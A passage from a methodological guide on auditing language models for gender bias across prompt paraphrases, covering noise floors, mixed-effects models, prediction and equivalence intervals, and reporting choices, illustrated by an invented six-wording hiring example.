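The repeated runs show how often answers change when the prompt doesn't, a rate Young and Matthews call the noise floor. It can be high even at a temperature of zero. In one comparison at that setting, Gan and colleagues found that a model's answer about a stereotype changed at least once across three paraphrases in 10.5% of cases, and across three identical prompts in 6.3%. An auditor who ran each paraphrase only once would have attributed the whole 10.5% to wording, although more than half of it would have occurred without any rewording. The difference of about 4 percentage points had a 95% interval from 1.0 to 7.5, so the wording probably had some effect.

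Refusals and neutral responses need their own categories in the data. Gan and colleagues treat an abstention as missing, never as evidence of no bias. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, marked multiple-choice answers wrong if the software couldn't interpret them. Either rule can be reasonable if the auditor chooses it in advance, but both will distort the gap if failures are more common for one gender. To check for this, Young and Matthews randomly reassigned the invalid answers among the patients within each case 20,000 times and compared the real imbalance with the shuffled ones, a test that isn't affected by cases that fail for every patient.

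The scoring also needs checking. In *Flaw or Artifact*, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across 12 prompt templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005 when another model judged the answers. Gringras found that detecting refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Reading a sample of answers under each wording takes little effort and can catch such errors.

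Finally, the auditor can add a disparity of known size to the data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, and see whether the analysis recovers it. If the analysis misses an added gap of 3 points, then finding no gap in the original data is little evidence that no such gap exists.

### Separating the gap from the wording

The following model divides each answer into parts:

*outcome = baseline + gender effect + wording effect + gender-by-wording effect + name and item effects + error*

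The baseline is the average outcome for men, say a 50% chance of an interview. The gender effect is the average amount added for women across wordings, say 3.5 percentage points. The wording effect is the change that a wording makes for women and men alike. For example, "Do you recommend interviewing this applicant?" might make the model stricter and lower everyone's chance by 8 points. The gender-by-wording effect is the further change that applies only to women under that wording, say −5.5 points. Men would then have a 42% chance (50 − 8) and women a 40% chance (50 + 3.5 − 8 − 5.5), a gap of −2 percentage points.

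Name effects are differences between individual names of the same gender, and item effects are differences between applications, some of which are stronger than others. Error is the remaining variation, including differences between identical runs.

Subtracting the men's average from the women's under one wording removes the baseline and the wording effect. If the names and applications are well balanced, this leaves, apart from error:

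*gap under a wording = gender effect + gender-by-wording effect*

A finding survives rewording if this gap stays about the same across wordings, and the variance of the gender-by-wording effect measures this directly. Suppose the average gap is 4 points in favor of women and the gaps follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is 1 point, the model favors women under nearly every wording. If it is 4 points, the model favors men under about 16% of wordings. The variance of the wording effect doesn't matter, because a wording that makes the model equally strict with everyone leaves the gap unchanged.

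Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because it combines fixed effects with random ones. A fixed effect is a single number to estimate, such as the average gap. For a random effect, the analyst treats the observed values as draws from a larger population and estimates how widely that population varies. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, treated prompt formats as fixed effects and found that labeling the options with capital instead of lowercase letters raised accuracy by 6 percentage points. That estimate describes those two formats, so an auditor who wants to know about untested wordings needs to treat wording as random.

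*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding questions to a benchmark can't remove the error that comes from having only a few AI judges. A small number of wordings limits a gender audit in the same way. Leaving aside names and items, the relationship is:

*variance of the average gap = gender-by-wording variance / number of wordings + noise variance / total number of answers*

Only more wordings reduce the first part.

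The mixed-effects model can be hard to fit because each name in an audit belongs to only one gender. The software may be unable to separate a gender effect from the effects of a few unusual names. Vohra and Ravikiran had this problem with race. When they added four times as much data, their model attributed too much of the variation to names and produced an interval five times as wide as before. They switched to a simpler regression for all the samples. Calculating one gap per wording by hand, as in the next example, is a good check on the software's results.

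For yes-or-no answers, auditors often fit the statistical model to log-odds instead of percentages. If almost everyone gets an interview under one wording, the gender gap in percentage points can only be small, and that could look like a gender-by-wording effect.

### Six wordings and a seventh

In this invented example, the gap is the percentage of women recommended for an interview minus the percentage of men:

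| Wording | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Should we interview this applicant? | +6 |
| Should we offer this applicant an interview? | +5 |
| Should this applicant get an interview? | +1 |
| Do you recommend interviewing this applicant? | −2 |
| Should we invite this applicant to an interview? | +7 |
| Would you recommend this applicant for an interview? | +4 |

The mean is 3.5 points. The squared differences from the mean add up to 57.5, and dividing by 5 (one less than the number of wordings) gives a variance of 11.5 and a standard deviation of 3.39. Two intervals follow from these numbers. The multiplier 2.57 comes from the t distribution, which allows for how little six values reveal about the spread:

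*95% interval for the mean = 3.5 ± 2.57 × 3.39 / √6 = −0.1 to 7.1*

*95% prediction interval = 3.5 ± 2.57 × 3.39 × √(1 + 1/6) = −5.9 to 12.9*

The interval for the mean estimates the average gap over all the wordings the claim covers. It barely includes zero, so the auditor can't rule out that the average is zero. The prediction interval estimates the gap under a single new wording and extends far on both sides of zero. A seventh paraphrase could favor men by 5 points and still be consistent with the table.

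The auditor can say that the model favored women under five of these six wordings, by 3.5 points on average. The data don't support the general claim that the model favors women, or the claim that it treats women and men equally. Five out of six is weak evidence of a general preference, because six fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time.

An auditor who had tested only "Should we invite this applicant to an interview?" would have reported a gap of 7 points. With enough answers, that gap would have been statistically significant, and the auditor would have had no sign of a problem.

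Testing more wordings would narrow the estimate of the average more than the range expected for the next result. With 24 wordings and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval for the mean would be 2.1 to 4.9, clearly above zero, but the prediction interval would still run from −3.7 to 10.7. The auditor could then say that the model favors women on average, but not that it will do so under any particular wording.

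Some of the spread in the table is sampling noise. With 1,250 independent answers per gender and about half of them "yes", each gap would have a standard error of 2 points. Noise would then account for 4 of the 11.5 variance, leaving 7.5 for the gender-by-wording effect, a standard deviation of 2.7 instead of 3.39. The gap of −2 would be only one standard error below zero, which is weak evidence that this wording favors men.

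Both intervals assume that the wordings are a random sample from all those the claim covers, and that the gaps roughly follow a normal distribution. The first assumption is rarely true. One person wrote these six questions in one sitting, and they resemble one another more than questions from six employers would. The prediction interval is therefore probably too narrow for the gaps that employers' own wordings would produce. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, make the assumption more defensible by defining a set of possible variants and drawing from it at random. But they treat every variant as equally likely, and real wordings are not equally likely.

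Lior and colleagues also offer a way to choose the number of wordings. They run an inexpensive model on 100 wordings, then look for the smallest sample whose mean and variance usually fall within 0.01 of the values for all 100. That sample size differed between models and benchmarks. They apply the method to accuracy, so a gender audit would have to apply it to the gender gap instead, which is usually much smaller and noisier.

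Very small samples of wordings are nearly useless for predicting the result of a new wording. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies as a sample from a larger set of possible strategies. With three wordings and a standard deviation of 3.39, the prediction interval for a gender gap would extend about 17 points on each side of the mean.

For a fixed total number of answers, using more wordings with fewer answers to each is usually better. Gan and colleagues compared ways of dividing 200 answers per model among prompt templates. When all 200 came from one template, the estimate differed from the model's overall bias score by 10.63 points on average, compared with 1.86 points when they were spread at random over 360 templates. Those templates also varied the task, the model's role and the tone, so paraphrases alone would probably improve the estimate less.

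### When the claim is that there is no gap

A result that isn't significant may only mean that the audit was too small. A rough guide to what an audit could have found is the minimum detectable difference, the true gap that it would detect 80% of the time:

*minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × standard error*

In the six-wording example, the standard error of the mean is 3.39/√6, or 1.38, so the smallest average gap the audit could reliably detect is about 3.9 points. The true figure is somewhat higher because there are so few wordings. The audit could therefore easily have missed an average gap of 3 points.

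To claim that a gap is absent or negligible, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses a margin within which a gap would be too small to matter, and fixes it in advance. The usual version of the test consists of two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, and the gap passes if its whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of 5 points either way, the gap in the example fails because its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 6.3.

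A difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to pass the test. Gringras tested whether models become less safe inside scaffolds, software that has them work in steps or check their own answers. One scaffold lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, which was statistically significant but within the 2-point margin.

The margin needs a justification. For pain ratings from 0 to 10, Young and Matthews used 1 point, half the change that matters clinically to patients with chronic pain. They acknowledge that this is wide for a difference between groups, so they also tested narrower margins. On the clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences in ratings were within a quarter of a point.

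The average gap can fall within the equivalence margin even when the gaps under individual wordings don't, since +10 and −10 average to zero. Gringras's pooled results hid a similar split between models. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. To claim that no ordinary wording produces a meaningful gap, an auditor should require the prediction interval, not just the interval for the mean, to fit inside that margin.

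### When there are several analyses or several tests

After collecting the answers, the auditor still has to decide whether to count refusals as missing or as "no", whether to measure the gap as a difference or a ratio, and whether to include all names or only those whose gender the model recognized. These three choices alone allow eight analyses. A specification curve plots the estimates from all eight in order of size. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) places a grid beneath each curve that marks the choices behind every estimate, so a reader can see which choice changes the result.

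In Gringras's curves, one scaffold's effect changed with the analysis. This scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticizes the first one's answer, slightly lowered safety in the main analysis, but 74.2% of 384 exploratory analyses showed a significant improvement. Another scaffold's negative effect was significant in all 18 analyses of the main curve.

A specification curve is worth the effort when reasonable people could score the same answers differently. But its analyses share most of their data, so agreement among 90% of them is much weaker evidence than the same level of agreement among independent studies. An auditor can also shift the percentage in the direction they prefer by adding poor analyses.

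An auditor who tests each wording separately and picks out the significant ones needs to correct for multiple tests, but a single main test of the average gap needs no correction. The Holm procedure limits the chance of even one false finding. With six wordings, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/6 (about 0.008), the next below 0.05/5, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and suits long lists of results that someone will follow up.

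Correcting for multiple comparisons matters most for a claim that the gap reverses, because that claim depends on results from individual wordings. The auditor needs a statistically significant gap in each direction after correction. Estimates with opposite signs under two wordings aren't enough, since noise alone can produce them when the true gap is small.

### Which figure to report

Researchers can report the same six results as an average gap of 3.5 points, a range from −2 to +7, a worst case of 7, or the gap under the wording a product uses. *State of What Art?* (2024) argues that the choice should depend on the purpose. It recommends averaging over many prompts to measure robustness, and using each model's best prompt to compare models that a developer might build into a product.

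The average is useful for a general statement about a model, but it can stay steady while individual answers change. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing typically changed a model's overall accuracy by 5 percentage points or less. But for some models, on up to 23% of questions, either the original answer was right and the most common answer across the paraphrases was wrong, or the reverse. In a hiring audit, a stable average gap could likewise hide applications where the woman does better under one wording and the man under another.

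The range of gaps shows how much the wordings disagree, but it grows as the auditor tries more of them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that each additional paraphrase brought more distinct answers. If gaps have a standard deviation of 3.39 points, the expected range is 8.6 points with six wordings and 13.2 with 24. Audits with different numbers of wordings can therefore be compared by standard deviation but not by range. The worst case also grows with the number of wordings, and it tends to come from whichever wording had the most noise. It is still the right figure for showing how badly a system could behave, provided that the auditor confirms it with new answers.

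An employer who screens every applicant with one fixed prompt should care most about the gap under that prompt. If the prompt is "Should this applicant get an interview?", the relevant estimate is +1, whatever the other wordings produce. But if the employer chose that wording because its gap was among the smallest, the estimate is probably too favorable, since the gap was small partly by luck. Retesting the prompt on new applications would correct for this. The result also no longer applies once someone edits the prompt or replaces the model.

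An auditor can report all four, along with every gap and the exact prompts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) argues that prompts should be treated as part of the method and disclosed like code and data.

The table applies only if the model recognized the gender cues. The six-wording example belongs in the last row because its average could be zero and none of its estimates shows a reversal.

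| Outcome | What the audit found | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | With several types of cue, the prediction interval excludes zero and is narrow enough to give a useful size | The model favors women by about this much when asked this question, across the kinds of wording and cue tested |
| Stable in sign only | With several types of cue, the prediction interval excludes zero but is wide | The model favors women, by an amount that depends on the wording |
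| Tied to one cue | The gap survives rewording with one type of cue, and equivalence tests find it negligible with the others | The model responds to this cue in this way, which may not be a response to gender |
| Reversing | After correction, some wordings significantly favor women and others men | The direction depends on the wording, so no general statement about whom the model favors is justified |
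| Undetected | The interval for the average gap includes zero, with no established reversal | If an equivalence test succeeds, any average gap is smaller than the margin. If not, the audit found no average gap but could have missed one of a stated size |
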